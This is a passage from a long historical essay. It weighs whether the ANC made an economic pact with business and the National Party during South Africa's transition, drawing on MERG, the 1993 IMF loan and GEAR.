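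The government was under heavy pressure too. Cronin himself lists financial sanctions, an arms embargo, a deepening economic crisis and a defeat by Cuban and Angolan troops in southern Angola among its troubles. In *Reflecting on the struggle for democracy*, a 2015 reply to a later paper by Saul, Turok quotes Niel Barnard, the former head of the National Intelligence Service, who concluded that the government should stop hesitating "because the scales were tipping against us". If Barnard was right, the ANC could perhaps have waited and asked for more, as Kasrils now believes. But more people would have died in the meantime, and nobody could know when the government would give way.

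Critics have a better answer when they ask whose consent the ANC needed. Soldiers, police and officials could have wrecked the transition by force or sabotage, and the settlement gave them secure jobs and pensions. Mine owners and bankers commanded no troops, so the military argument explains the sunset clauses better than the property clause. The two groups did overlap, since many of the army's part-time soldiers were farmers, and the NP's voters had houses and savings to lose. That might explain why the NP wanted a general protection for property, but it does not explain a lower tax on companies.

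### Nationalisation and the danger of civil war

Petersen tried to close this gap when he answered Kasrils in an October 2013 speech to young education activists. He argued that the ANC could not have reached any settlement while insisting on the nationalisation promised in the Freedom Charter, and that the result would have been a racial and tribal civil war. Even a "victory", he argued, would probably have left a ruined country, a harsher government and deeper poverty.

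Petersen was once well to the left of Kasrils. The ANC suspended him in 1979 and expelled him in 1985, after he and others argued that the fight against apartheid should also be a fight for socialism, led by organised workers with the means to defend themselves. In the 1980s he expected any settlement to break down and believed that democratic central planning could work. He now says he was wrong about both. His judgement deserves more weight than a minister's would, because he had no record in office to protect and was giving up a position for which he had made some sacrifices.

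He also conceded that it was "beyond question" that some ANC leaders had been ready and even eager to sell out, but he thought the world economy had made the fundamental difference. Firms that produce for a world market can afford better technology than firms that produce for a small national one, so their goods become steadily cheaper. A country that shuts out those goods has to take over more and more of its own economy, becomes poorer and more repressive, and eventually gives way. Petersen thought the Soviet Union had collapsed for this reason and that a nationalised South Africa would have followed.

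Cronin took a similar view of what was possible. The Marxist article *The policies of the South African Communist Party* complains that he called the wholesale expropriation of capitalists "unrealistic" without explaining why. Petersen does give an explanation, but it shows that nationalisation would have failed in the long run, not that it would have started a war. He supports the claim about war only with his own judgement.

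The record of the talks gives that judgement limited support. Hirsch recounts that Mandela told some 300 white executives in May 1990 that nationalisation should remain an option. The ANC also threatened to take back any state company that the NP sold, and the NP halted sales until after the election. So the ANC kept nationalisation as an option for almost two years, and the threat was useful. But keeping it as an option fell short of making it a final demand, and Mandela was already reassuring investors by the time the formal talks were properly under way. A critic can fairly ask what the ANC got in return for dropping the threat so early.

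Some critics would add that wholesale nationalisation is the wrong test. An article on ZNetwork points out that Mandela also turned away from milder Keynesian alternatives, and asks how the ANC could have carried out a limited nationalisation of key industries. White South Africans seem unlikely to have gone to war over the MERG report or Terreblanche's tax of half a per cent. Petersen himself exempts land from his argument because he finds nothing in the constitution to prevent its thorough redistribution.

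Even hostile critics accept that the danger of violence was real. Saul conceded in *Magical Market Realism*, written shortly before the 1999 election, that the transition had been more peaceful and more democratic than most observers had expected in the late 1980s. Critics and defenders of the settlement disagree over how much of the economic programme the ANC had to give up to get that result.

### The finances the ANC inherited

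In *Madiba choreographed a new jive*, Dharani (2026) says that Mandela inherited a bankrupt economy and that a vengeful upheaval might have destroyed the state he needed to deliver justice. "Bankrupt" is too strong, but the finances were bad and had recently become much worse. The table gives Hirsch's figures, mostly from the Reserve Bank and the World Bank.

| Measure | Earlier | Around the change of government |
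|---|---|---|
| Budget deficit, including the homelands | 4–5% of GDP on average, 1978–1991 | 9.5% in 1992–93, just under 8% in 1993–94 |
| Government debt | 37.2% of GDP in 1991 | 40.4% in 1993, 49.0% in 1995 |
| Interest, as a share of government spending | 8.3% in 1978–1982 | 14.0% in 1992–93 |
| Public employees' pay, as a share of government spending | 26.5% in 1978–1982 | 35.5% in 1992–93 |
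| Net capital flows | At least R5 billion a year leaving for a decade | R5.7 billion out in 1993, R4.4 billion in during 1994 |

The homelands were the territories to which the apartheid government had assigned Africans, and their payrolls had more than doubled between 1981 and 1992. Some ANC supporters suspected that the NP had run up the deficit deliberately to constrain its successor. Whatever the motive, more money went on wages and interest and less on roads, schools and other investment.

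The country was also short of foreign currency. Through most of the 1990s the Reserve Bank held only about $2–3 billion, often less than the cost of two months' imports. The net amount it had promised to deliver at future dates was often six or seven times what it held. It therefore had very little foreign currency to defend the rand if investors panicked.

The ANC's position was no better. The Soviet Union and its allies had supported the armed struggle for decades, but that support ended as the talks began. Zibi notes that only Sweden still backed the movement, and that Swedish money was not enough to look after its thousands of fighters and other exiles.

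Hirsch argues that the ANC reasonably concluded from these figures that if it borrowed heavily and made a mistake, it would have to ask the IMF for a rescue and accept the IMF's conditions. Its leaders cut the deficit to keep control of policy. Hirsch acknowledges the irony that they protected themselves from international financiers by adopting policies the financiers approved of.

Critics doubt that the constraint was this tight. A debt of 40 per cent of GDP is not especially high, and the government turned down offers of credit. The newspaper owner Tony O'Reilly urged it to borrow and "jump-start" the economy. Bond argues in *In Power in Pretoria* that the World Bank took the leading role in setting the terms, and he counts more than a dozen of its missions to South Africa between 1990 and 1994. But by Hirsch's account, the Bank's economists wanted the new government to invest more and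 tolerate a larger deficit than the ANC would accept. This account undermines Bond's claim about who set the terms, but it supports the wider case against the ANC, because the party's leaders were more cautious than the Bank.

Hirsch gives two other reasons why the government refused the loans. Ministers doubted that the departments they had inherited could spend the money well, a doubt he considers fully justified. They also thought a spending squeeze would help them reform the civil service. Neither reason has much to do with hostile investors.

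The financial position had changed by June 1995, after 18 months in which R18.6 billion more came into the country than left it. Most of it was short-term money that could leave again quickly. The danger was real, and the rand lost about 20 per cent of its value between February and May 1996, just before the government announced GEAR. Hirsch puts part of the blame on Chris Stals, the Reserve Bank governor whom the ANC had kept on, because his high interest rates attracted short-term money and discouraged long-term investment. The interim constitution had made the bank independent, so elected ministers could not simply overrule him. To that extent, the settlement helped create the constraint that its defenders cite.

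### Whether the ANC had anything to sell

Thabo Mbeki and his finance minister, Trevor Manuel, also defended the government's record by arguing that the ANC had always accepted a mixed economy with a large private sector, so its leaders had betrayed nothing. Saul quotes Mbeki telling an ANC conference in 2002 that the organisation was by definition "not a movement whose mission is to fight for the victory of socialism".

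Hirsch provides the best evidence for this. In 1956 Mandela wrote that the Freedom Charter's nationalisation clause would break up the monopolies and allow a prosperous black business class to develop, so that "private enterprise will boom as never before". Britain's Labour government had recently nationalised coal, railways and steel without abolishing capitalism. The ANC's 1988 constitutional guidelines called for a mixed economy. At a meeting with white South Africans in Lusaka in 1989, the ANC said that a change of legal owner did not by itself give society control of an industry, and warned that Mozambique had damaged its industries by nationalising too early.

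There was also continuity in personnel, as Manuel took over the ANC's economic policy department in 1992 and several of its other economists became ministers or senior officials after 1994. In Commonwealth Oral Histories' *Interview with Aziz Pahad*, the exile who became deputy foreign minister recalls most South African activists as "left Social Democrats".

Yet Hirsch describes the ANC's policy as having come full circle, which implies that it had first moved away. In 1969 the ANC declared that it could not deal with poverty unless the country's basic wealth was at the disposal of the whole people. The "Green Book", a 1979 strategy paper, went further. Its drafters all believed that the revolution should eventually lead to socialism, but thought it unwise for the ANC to say so, because it needed the widest possible support. If the leaders were vaguer in public than in private, their moderate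 public documents are poor evidence of what they believed. The Green Book also shows that the ANC's followers had some reason to expect more than they got.

Turok, who had been in the movement since the 1950s, remembers the change as a retreat. When the leadership briefed his London branch on the bill of rights planned for the constitutional guidelines, he could plainly see that it contained no social and economic rights. He accepts that there was "slippage" on the economy in the 1980s, when Mbeki and others held talks with Esterhuyse and other go-betweens. Those talks began before the unbanning, so the slippage started earlier than many critics suppose.

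Much of the continuity in the ANC's position comes from the phrase "mixed economy", which describes almost any country with both private companies and a government. Hirsch says that economists who wanted a strongly interventionist state brought the term into the ANC, and that by 1992 Mandela was using it to mean capitalism with a welfare state. The ANC could therefore keep the phrase while greatly changing what it meant by it. Mbeki and Manuel are right that the ANC never promised to abolish private business, but that does not answer Terreblanche, who did not want to abolish it either and whose complaint was about redistribution.

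### What the constitution left open

Other defenders concede that redistribution has fallen short but disagree with critics about who is responsible. According to TimesLIVE's *Mbhazima Shilowa* (2020), Shilowa, a former trade union leader and provincial premier, argued on Twitter that CODESA had only opened the way to elections, an interim constitution and the end of the homelands. He said the final constitution was a framework for social and economic transformation, and that it was up to the government of the day to use it.

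Naidu (2026), in *Mandela's dream betrayed by each of his Presidential successors*, blames Mbeki for a costly arms deal and for his stance on HIV and AIDS. He blames Jacob Zuma for public money spent on his private home and for state capture, the looting of state companies, and Cyril Ramaphosa for the scandal over foreign cash hidden at his game farm. Mhlungu (2026), in *Mandela's legacy does not exonerate our generation*, also wants South Africans to stop sorting the past into heroes and villains.

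This argument is weakened by the fact that the government adopted GEAR while Mandela was president, when many of the ministers responsible had helped to negotiate the settlement or to write the ANC's policy during the talks. The scandals Naidu cites can explain wasted money and failing services, but not why the government chose tight budgets and lower company taxes in its first years. The argument also conflicts with the one about finances, since a government cannot have been both free to redistribute and unable to afford it. Defenders can resolve this contradiction by applying the two arguments to different periods, because any financial excuse the ANC had in 1994 was much weaker by the early 2000s. The deficit was down to 1.9 per cent of GDP by 2001, and government debt had fallen back to about 40 per cent by 2003.

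### Hirsch's second thoughts

In *Season of hope*, Hirsch credited the ANC government with a consistent philosophy. The state would improve the lives of the poor, as in northern Europe, promote industry and exports, as in East Asia, and keep its budgets conservative to avoid coming under its creditors' control. He pointed out that between 1990–91 and 1995–96 defence fell from 16 to 9 per cent of the budget, while welfare rose by 3.5 percentage points and education by 1.6. He did not think the shift dramatic, and he conceded that policy in the late 1990s might have been too tight.

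Ten years later, after Malema had criticised Mandela at the Oxford Union, Hirsch went further. In *How compromises and mistakes hobbled South Africa's economy*, he accepted that decisions before and after 1994 had quite likely contributed to the country's slow transformation. He said that established business had waged "a concerted campaign" to preserve the structure of the economy, and had pursued it in meetings with the ANC in the 1980s and early 1990s. Hirsch, a former chief economist in the presidency, thus confirmed a large part of the critics' account of what business wanted.

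Hirsch then listed what the ANC might have done if it had not been worried about economic stability and "constantly looking over its shoulder":

- redistribute wealth and land more radically
- require the Reserve Bank to aim for full employment, as the American central bank does
- use competition policy to break up dominant firms, and not only to punish them for bad behaviour
- pursue a more vigorous industrial policy
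- give small businesses more committed support
- move faster to change the layout of cities that apartheid had divided by race

The constitution clearly stood in the way of only one of these. It made protecting the value of the currency the Reserve Bank's primary object, so giving the bank an equal duty to create jobs would probably have needed an amendment. The property clause would have made land reform more expensive but would not have prevented it. The other four needed ordinary laws, money and determination. On Hirsch's evidence, the ANC held back mostly because it feared how investors would react, and only to a small extent because of the written settlement.

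He also listed plain mistakes, such as freeing agricultural markets too radically and reforming basic education badly. He suggested separating the errors the ANC could have avoided from those that were hard to avoid in a negotiated transition, but did not do so himself. Critics and defenders would probably disagree about how to classify most of them.

### Mistakes or class interest

Cronin, too, spoke of mistakes and accepted much of Saul's criticism of the ANC's record, but he rejected the charge of betrayal. He argued that the ANC's supporters had stayed active, if unevenly, throughout the talks, and so the negotiations never became a comfortable elite pact. He also did not think the outcome was final. When consultants recommended handing the two most profitable freight railways to private operators, the unions took part in joint planning teams, and the government agreed to keep the whole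 network public.

Saul replied that anyone who calls a policy a mistake concedes that other options existed. He also thought "mistake" the wrong word for decisions that suited the people who took them. In his view the ANC's leaders were becoming a new elite that stood to gain from an alliance with global business and a passive membership. Cronin had recently told an Irish interviewer that the ANC risked going the way of Zimbabwe's ruling party, and had then apologised to the ANC's national executive after a furious meeting. Saul took this as a sign that the left had much less room inside the ANC than Cronin claimed.

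Later research supports Saul on that point. The article *'We've got the state. Where's the power?'* (2026), in the Review of African Political Economy, examines the Communist Party's part in running the state since 1994 and finds that the party repeatedly failed to play the progressive role open to it. This finding does not prove that class interest produced the policies of 1996. People with no stake in business can also misjudge an economy, and the ANC's economists openly stated their reasons for caution at the time.

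Turok rejected the class explanation when Saul repeated it in 2015. He said the ANC's leaders in exile had been "far from an elite" and included working-class communists such as Moses Kotane and J. B. Marks. But Saul was writing about a middle class that was still forming, and the leaders' humble origins do not show what they hoped to become. Moeletsi Mbeki even treats their lack of property as the reason business could buy them so easily. Turok is more convincing on the danger of a civil war that neither side could win. He conceded much on the economy, agreeing that the property and sunset clauses had been a guarantee against radical measures.

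### A warning from the Mbeki Foundation

In September 2026 the Thabo Mbeki Foundation, which the former president established, published a 123-page paper on the quarrel between South Africa and the United States. Kathrada (2026), in *Mbeki Foundation warns abandoning redress risks racial rupture in South Africa*, reports that the paper responds partly to Afrikaner organisations that went to Washington in February 2025 to seek support for cultural autonomy and a development fund. The foundation argues that 32 years is too short a time to undo centuries of discrimination, and draws a comparison with the United States, where black disadvantage has persisted long after the civil rights laws. It warns of serious instability if South Africa gives up on redress while Afrikaner groups pursue autonomy.

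Most defenders of the settlement say that peace required leaving wealth in place, while the foundation now says that peace depends on moving more of it. Both claims can be true if the settlement was meant to allow time for a gradual transfer, which is roughly what Slovo and Kasrils thought they were agreeing to. But Mbeki was president for nine years, with a large majority in parliament and, towards the end, sound public finances, so his critics can reasonably ask why so much of the transfer was still to come when he left office.

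## Was an economic bargain struck, and who struck it?

Terreblanche dated the bargain to September 1992. According to Padayachee's summary of his 2012 book, the minerals-energy complex decided that month that the secret talks had constrained the ANC on economic policy, and on the 26th it told the NP that it could accept the sunset clauses. The government and the ANC signed their Record of Understanding the same day. Padayachee could not tell from the book what happened on 26 September. He assumes that Terreblanche, who was not at the meetings, had unnamed contacts at the Development Bank, in which case the account is second-hand.

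The dates do not fit very well either. *Ready to Govern*, his main sign that the ANC had given way, came out four months before the supposed agreement. The sunset clauses were a concession to the NP, which hardly needed permission from business to accept them, unless business had asked it to hold out until the economic terms were safe. Mandela had also begun to retreat from nationalisation long before the supposed agreement. Freund, in *Swimming Against the Tide*, a history of the ANC's economic debates in 1991–1994, finds him already wavering in May 1990. In November 1991 Mandela wrote in the Financial Times that the country had to choose between nationalisation and foreign investment. He first clearly rejected radical policies in a speech in Pittsburgh on 6 December, some weeks before the Davos meeting that Kasrils remembers as the turning point. Mandela changed his mind in public over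 nearly two years, which looks more like persuasion than a deal made on a particular night.

### What the archives and interviews showed

Padayachee and Van Niekerk made the most thorough search for evidence in *Shadow of Liberation* (2019), using archives and 35 interviews with participants to find out whether someone had pushed the ANC towards the market or its leaders had gone willingly. They conclude, in a passage quoted by The Conversation, that ANC policymakers were "intellectually seduced in comfortable surroundings and eventually outmanoeuvred". In their account, the old state's economic officials and pro-market interests at home and abroad outmanoeuvred the policymakers.

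In *Shadows of Liberation*, an article that summarised the research before the book came out, Padayachee and van Niekerk call the claim of a conspiracy among the ANC, Western governments, the apartheid state and the international lenders "unproven". They accept that the Brenthurst meetings took place and that business spent time and money on changing the ANC's mind, but they could not find an agreement. They could have missed one, because people who make secret agreements seldom keep minutes and have little reason to confess. But Padayachee had good reason to look hard, since he had found the story plausible in 2013 and had sat on the steering committee of MERG, the research group whose report the ANC rejected.

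The two researchers did find evidence of secret meetings, apparently at the Development Bank's headquarters, but these began in September 1995 and the participants were economists drafting GEAR. Terreblanche or his informants may have conflated two sets of meetings, or both sets may have taken place in the same building.

Padayachee and van Niekerk attribute the ANC's change of policy mainly to a mismatch in expertise. The outgoing government still controlled the Treasury, the Reserve Bank and a central economic advisory service, whose officials had been moving towards market policies since about 1980. The ANC had a small Department of Economic Policy that spent much of its time meeting investors, farmers and businesspeople. The researchers found little sign that the department had written down and debated its options, even on the independence of the Reserve Bank. The department had weak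 links to the constitutional negotiators and weaker ones to the ANC's branches. In most cases, the NP's economic proposals went through almost by default.

Many of the department's members learned their economics in courses lasting a few weeks, run by the World Bank and by firms such as J.P. Morgan. Trevor Manuel attended one in Washington early in 1992 and, according to Freund, spoke with conviction about his policies from then on. Cyril Ramaphosa had put Manuel forward to run the department, a job Ramaphosa considered minor and suitable as a reward for a loyal activist.

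Derek Keys was especially good at using this advantage. He was a businessman who had joined the last NP cabinet on the advice of the magnate Anton Rupert. He met Manuel and the trade unionist Alec Erwin regularly and convinced them that the public finances were in serious danger. Erwin told Freund that by 1992 he and his colleagues were worried about "an Argentinian style super inflation". According to *ANC's past policies worth revisiting* (Mail & Guardian, 2018), Keys seems to have charmed his ANC colleagues, who respected him enormously.

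"Outmanoeuvred" describes Manuel and Erwin better than it describes Thabo Mbeki. Freund describes Mbeki as resisting socialist language inside the ANC from the late 1970s and taking the existing world economic order for granted. Mbeki had also planned many of the early meetings with business himself. He already favoured the policies, so nobody needed to manoeuvre him into them, and Freund thinks he was probably the central figure in the shift after Mandela.

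The study's most surprising evidence comes from senior Anglo American executives, who told the researchers that business had expected to concede more redistribution than the ANC turned out to want. This is easy to say twenty years later. But according to the Mail & Guardian article, some companies had prepared economic models with redistributive budgets, which they probably would not have done if they had already secured a promise that there would be none. If the executives are right, the ANC gave up more redistribution than it had to, and the critics' claim that business insisted on firm guarantees before accepting majority rule looks doubtful.

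### The MERG report

The ANC did have its own economists. Padayachee's *Ideas and Power* traces MERG to Mandela's visit to Canada in June 1990, when he said the movement urgently needed to understand economic policy before negotiations began. A Canadian state agency, the International Development Research Centre, organised a team of economists, who recommended a group to do research and train people. Mandela launched MERG in November 1991. His brief for the group was cautious and stressed the need to conciliate business.

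Vella Pillay, a South African exile who had worked for many years at the Bank of China in London, soon took over as director. The other dominant voices were three Marxist economists from British universities: Laurence Harris, John Sender and Ben Fine, who had helped develop the idea of the minerals-energy complex. The group produced 45 research papers in two years. It was also supposed to train 200 to 300 black economists by April 1994. Freund calls this target a fantasy, though Padayachee notes that the group sent some leading Treasury officials on courses.

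The final report, *Making Democracy Work*, proposed growth in two phases. In the first, the state would invest heavily in housing, education, health and infrastructure, which would create jobs and customers. In the second, private companies would invest more because they would have a bigger market and better-trained workers. The old government's Normative Economic Model assumed the reverse, that public investment would crowd out private investment. MERG's more specific proposals included:

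- 2,000 clinics, as a first step towards a national health service
- state-funded schooling for everyone and basic education for adults
- a national minimum wage, which by one hostile estimate would have doubled the incomes of the poorest workers
- a capital gains tax and higher taxes on the well-off
- land redistribution aimed mainly at food security and at rural women
- a Reserve Bank under state supervision, with some autonomy
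- a savings bank for ordinary people, possibly run through the post office

The report projected that the budget deficit would rise at first and then fall as growth brought in more tax. Padayachee explained in *Dealing with the IMF*, an early 1994 article, that the government would balance its accounts over a reconstruction period of about ten years rather than every year. Critics have since remembered the report as a plan for nationalisation, which Padayachee and van Niekerk deny. They are right about the mines and the commercial banks, but according to Freund the report did propose nationalising the Reserve Bank, which had private shareholders.

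Nicoli Nattrass, an economist at the University of Cape Town, thought MERG's plan could not have worked. Freund summarises several of her articles as arguing that MERG's policies were desirable, but that the ANC could not adopt them because business would disapprove. If companies distrusted the government, they would hold back investment, and MERG's second phase would not begin. The economist Terence Moll argued that this kind of spending boosts an economy briefly, then leads to high inflation and a shortage of foreign currency, as it had in Peru in the 1980s.

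Fine (1994), in "Politics and Economics in ANC Economic Policy", accused Nattrass of apologising to business for the ANC's arrival in power. He thought "business confidence" was close to an empty idea. If it means willingness to invest, more confidence brings more investment by definition. If it means a mood, it affects investment less than things such as the price of gold and the number of people with money to spend, and MERG's programme would have raised that number. He also complained that Nattrass asked only one side to reassure the other. Business could withhold investment, but the government and the unions could withhold social peace, so business had reason to offer decent wages and some investment of its own. He doubted that moderation would work, because South African companies would really gain confidence from being able to move their money abroad.

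Fine's comparison between the two threats is weaker than it looks. Every company benefits from social peace whether or not it helps pay for it, so each has a reason to leave the investing to others. A company can also move money quickly, while unrest builds slowly and hurts the government's own voters. Speed mattered because South Africa's reserves were so low. MERG had chosen Stephen Gelb to build its economic model, but he withdrew because he thought it paid too little attention to the outside world. Peter Brain, an Australian, then produced a model in a hurry without knowing the South African economy well.

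But Moll's example does not settle the question either. Freund points out that Peru had much less industry than South Africa and depended on foreign lenders in a way that South Africa did not. A government that kept its exchange controls could probably have started on MERG's first phase, at least on a modest scale, but the second phase is much more doubtful. Freund, who admires the report, notes that farmers later cut jobs partly because of minimum wages, and that the state's big housing programme did little to get small businesses going. He thinks MERG underestimated how hard it would be for a weak administration to redirect the economy.

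The ANC's leaders do not seem to have debated any of this with their members before dropping the report. When Pillay first presented it in November 1993, an editorial in Business Day called him an "economic populist" with "quaint ideas". Hirsch, whose history later defended the ANC government's caution, had been a MERG researcher, but the presentation so horrified him that he complained to the ANC behind Pillay's back. At the launch on 3 December, Manuel publicly rejected the whole report. Walter Sisulu, one of Mandela's oldest comrades, had asked Pillay to "go slowly; I don't want you to be hurt". Pillay had obtained a foreword from Mandela, but it did not appear. Padayachee blames a veto by Manuel's department, while Freund writes that Mandela withdrew it.

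MERG's plan had detailed economics, but it had no mass following and few defenders with any power. The ANC members who were meant to supervise MERG had played little part, and the trade union federation COSATU had put its energy into the Reconstruction and Development Programme (RDP). That programme came out of four or five workshops with about 100 people at each. It had a mass following, but it contained very little economics and was vague about how the government would pay for anything. These weaknesses made it easier for the leadership to discard both of the left's plans, MERG's in 1993 and the RDP in 1996.

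### The IMF loan

Four days after the MERG launch, the Transitional Executive Council held its first meeting, with the policy statement for the $850 million loan first on the agenda. Critics often treat the loan as the way outsiders took control of ANC policy.

According to *Looking to the Future*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, South African officials badly needed foreign currency, but neither they nor the Fund could contemplate an ordinary loan with full conditions before a democratic election. A drought and a fall in the gold price let them use a different Fund facility, which paid out quickly and with few conditions to countries that had temporarily lost export earnings or had to import more grain. The ANC still said no when a Fund team visited in April 1993, but it softened after the parties fixed an election date in July. In September, over breakfast in Washington, Mandela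 agreed with Michel Camdessus, the Fund's managing director, that the loan should go ahead. The loan itself was not secret, since the Los Angeles Times reported it within days in *Mandela Wins IMF Pledge of $850 Million* (1993).

The Fund did not normally ask for detailed promises with this kind of loan, but it wanted some this time because nobody knew what a new government would do. The policy letter warned against increases in real wages, stressed low inflation and freer trade, and promised to cut the deficit to 6 per cent of GDP within a few years. COSATU reportedly opposed the loan, arguing that the outgoing government had no mandate to negotiate wage restraint. Keys said that the ANC had accepted the principle. In early 1994 Padayachee criticised the ANC for negotiating in secret when it could have asked its members and friendly foreign governments for support.

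Padayachee and Fine (2018), in *The role and influence of the IMF on economic policy*, reproduce a letter to Manuel from Sender, one of the ANC's own advisers. Manuel had sent MERG a draft in early November and asked about the numbers in particular. Sender replied that the numbers mattered less, because words like "aim" and "about" already qualified them. He objected to the draft's economic theory, which he thought would close off many policies to the next government, and advised Manuel to approach the Clinton administration directly. The final version contained none of Sender's changes. Most South Africans could not have known what it said until March 1994, when someone leaked it to Business Day.

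Even so, the Fund had little power to enforce the letter. South Africa received the money in one payment, so the Fund had no later instalments to withhold, and the targets were loose. Tito Mboweni, then deputy head of the ANC's economics department, later insisted that there had been no conditions and that the statement matched *Ready to Govern*. Padayachee and Fine agree, and conclude that the loan was a stamp of approval and did not cause the ANC's change of policy. Terreblanche was right that the letter resembled GEAR, but this could be because some of the same people held the same views in 1993 and 1996.

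Padayachee and Fine also argue that South Africa never drew the money, but it did. They relied on a Treasury official who could not remember the Treasury ever drawing on an IMF facility. The IMF's *Compensatory Financing Purchases, January 1993*, a table of all such loans up to September 1999, records that South Africa drew the full amount on 28 December 1993, six days after the Fund's board approved it. The South African Reserve Bank's *Quarterly economic review* lists an IMF loan among the foreign credits that the country used in 1993. The Northern Miner's *Gold reserves rise in South Africa* reports that the reserves grew by 28.9 per cent that December and that economists attributed the rise to the loan. Padayachee and Fine's own table shows that South Africa repaid the loan in 1997 and 1998. The official may have been thinking only of the years after the election.

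The correction matters for one part of their argument, because they took the supposedly unused loan as a sign that the country had not really needed it. Reserves stood at about $2.1 billion in November 1993, so $850 million was substantial help, and the need for it gave the ANC an ordinary financial reason to sign. But drawing the money did not give the Fund any more control over what a later government did.

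When the board discussed the loan, its members mostly worried about the future. Fund staff had calculated that raising social spending on everyone to the level whites received would cost an extra 11 per cent of GDP, which they considered impossible to finance. The Canadian director, Douglas Smee, argued that the country could not ignore its social needs, and proposed lower interest rates and a weaker rand in exchange for a temporary freeze on wages and prices. The majority thought this dangerous. A less austere policy therefore had some support inside the Fund, and the ANC could have tried to build on it, much as Sender had suggested.

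Once in office, the ANC avoided borrowing from the IMF. Camdessus sent senior colleagues to South Africa in February and December 1995, but neither visit produced a loan request. Sikhakhane (2016), in *IMF may yet be SA's last resort*, recounts that in October 1996 Mandela agreed in principle to borrow billions of dollars, subject to his government's approval, but Mbeki and other ANC leaders stopped it. By then the government had adopted GEAR. Padayachee and Fine call this the worst of all possible worlds, "IMF-type policies without IMF financial support". Adopting such policies without a loan is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the IMF was dictating them.

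### How the government adopted GEAR

Padayachee and van Niekerk date the start of work on GEAR to September 1995, about five months before the rand began to fall. Hirsch attributes GEAR's timing and severity to the events of 1996. Both accounts can be partly right, since the currency crisis may have sped up work that officials had already begun and made the resulting policy more severe.

The document thanks 17 technical experts, of whom 16 were white and 16 were men. Six came from universities, three from the Development Bank, two each from the World Bank and the Reserve Bank, and four from government departments. Only seven had taken part in the liberation movement's earlier policy work. Manuel, by then finance minister, unveiled the document on 14 June 1996 and called it "non-negotiable". The version on the National Treasury's website sets targets of 6 per cent growth a year and 400,000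 new jobs a year by 2000.

The government refused to negotiate GEAR in the National Economic Development and Labour Council, which it had recently set up so that the state, business and the unions could negotiate such questions. The unions were the ANC's formal allies and had helped to elect it, yet ANC members in general first saw the strategy when the rest of the world did. Erwin, who was in the cabinet at the time, later told Freund that the secrecy had been counterproductive. Business had better access. Freund reports that the ANC's leaders, while promoting GEAR, listened respectfully to the Brenthurst Group, the circle of executives that Harry Oppenheimer had formed, and adopted some of its amendments.

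This is good evidence that large companies influenced an elected government, but weaker evidence of a pact, because there is no sign that the companies promised anything in return. GEAR depended on private investment, but no company had committed to invest.

### Before and after April 1994

Five of Bond's twelve "devils" predate the election: three terms of the interim constitution, the IMF loan and the terms of world trade membership. The other seven were decisions by the new government, which kept Keys and Stals in 1994, relaxed exchange controls from 1995, adopted GEAR in 1996 and made the remaining four over the rest of the decade.

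Even the first five did not bind the new government equally. The Fund had no hold over it once it had paid out the loan. The elected Constitutional Assembly voted on the property clause again. Freund notes that the ANC government cut tariffs faster than the international trade agreement required, so the agreement cannot explain all the damage that Bond describes. The debts and the Reserve Bank were the firmest commitments. How the ANC came to accept the bank's independence is unclear. Freund writes that the ANC's executive had voted for MERG's position and that independence was then arranged in secret. The Daily Maverick's *Negotiating liberation*, a review of the 2019 book, reports that the ANC negotiator Mac Maharaj recalled little resistance.

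The origin of the decision to keep Stals at the bank is also disputed. Bond says Camdessus pressed hard for it. An anonymous source told Padayachee and Fine that Mandela had already mentioned the idea to Stals at a chance meeting in 1991. One unnamed informant is thin evidence, but if the story is true, Mandela had made up his mind two years before the IMF loan.

The word "pact" implies that each side promised something and could punish the other for breaking its promise. That roughly describes the period before April 1994, when the NP still ran the state and the ANC could bring millions of people out on strike. It fits the later decisions badly. The NP left the Government of National Unity in mid-1996, within weeks of GEAR's release, so it was no longer a partner when the government let Old Mutual and Anglo American move their headquarters to London at the end of the decade. Business could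 still have been a partner, but if it had promised anything in return for the ANC's moderation, it would most obviously have promised to keep its capital in South Africa, and the government let it move capital out. Freund describes the ANC and the big corporations developing a mutually profitable relationship under Mbeki through black economic empowerment. That is closer to an alliance that grew after the election than to a pact made before it.

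### Other accounts of what the parties exchanged

The political scientist Steven Friedman has argued that the parties bargained over the constitution but never over the economy. Dikgang Moseneke, a former deputy chief justice, takes a similar view in his memoir, which the Daily Maverick review quotes: "There was no pact on how to achieve the equality and social justice" that the constitution promised. In his account, the negotiators never confronted the inequality built into the economy. Padayachee and van Niekerk found that the ANC's economists barely communicated with its constitutional negotiators, which helps to explain how the economy could be left out.

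The negotiators did agree on property, pensions, debts and the central bank, and from 1992 the government, business and the unions discussed tariffs, fuel prices and support for the car industry in a National Economic Forum, so it is too strong to say that economic terms were never negotiated. But nobody negotiated a general exchange, in which owners would have accepted, say, a wealth tax and a commitment to invest in return for secure property and moderate policies. On this reading, the critics are right that the ANC received too little for its restraint but wrong about why. The ANC got no such deal because it had not asked for one. Business apparently expected to concede more, so this may have been the ANC's most expensive mistake, though a government that had just watched capital leave for a decade could reasonably have feared that asking would start the flight again.

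Levy, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *South Africa*, take nearly the opposite view and find four linked bargains in the settlement:

1. The white economic elite and the new political leaders agreed on the rule of law and protection for private property, together with economic transformation, including black economic empowerment.
2. The ANC's own factions agreed to settle their rivalries through the party and the state.
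3. The new order promised the black middle class, and people close to joining it, that they could move up.
4. It promised the very poor a larger share of public money and services.

Most of these bargains consisted of implicit promises, so they did not require a night meeting. Levy and colleagues use an analogy from the economist Albert Hirschman to explain why people accepted them. A driver stuck in a tunnel cheers up when the next lane starts to move, because it suggests that his own lane will move soon. If his lane stays still, he eventually becomes furious. Similarly, poor South Africans could tolerate great inequality for some years because they expected their turn to come.

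The account usefully includes people outside the elite, who appear in the usual story of a pact only as victims. It also treats black economic empowerment as something both sides wanted, whereas Moeletsi Mbeki sees it as a bribe. Its weakness is that implicit bargains are hard to disprove. Almost any stable arrangement between rich and poor looks like a bargain afterwards, and the poor never had a chance to refuse or renegotiate this one. The third and fourth items are promises by the government, which its supporters could enforce only by voting for someone else.

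The historian Hermann Giliomee concludes that white leaders gave up power for few guarantees. The interim constitution mostly supports him, since it gave the NP no veto and only a temporary right to cabinet seats. A party that still commanded an undefeated army might have held out for more. But the Daily Maverick review quotes De Klerk as saying that the NP's greatest achievement in the unity government was to promote a balanced economic policy.

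De Klerk had some reason to be pleased, but the NP could not have enforced that policy after it left the cabinet. Officials whom the interim constitution kept in their jobs and companies that could invest or leave continued to influence the government without the party. Giliomee can therefore be right that white politicians secured very little, even though white owners kept most of what they had.

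## Who owns and earns what since 1994

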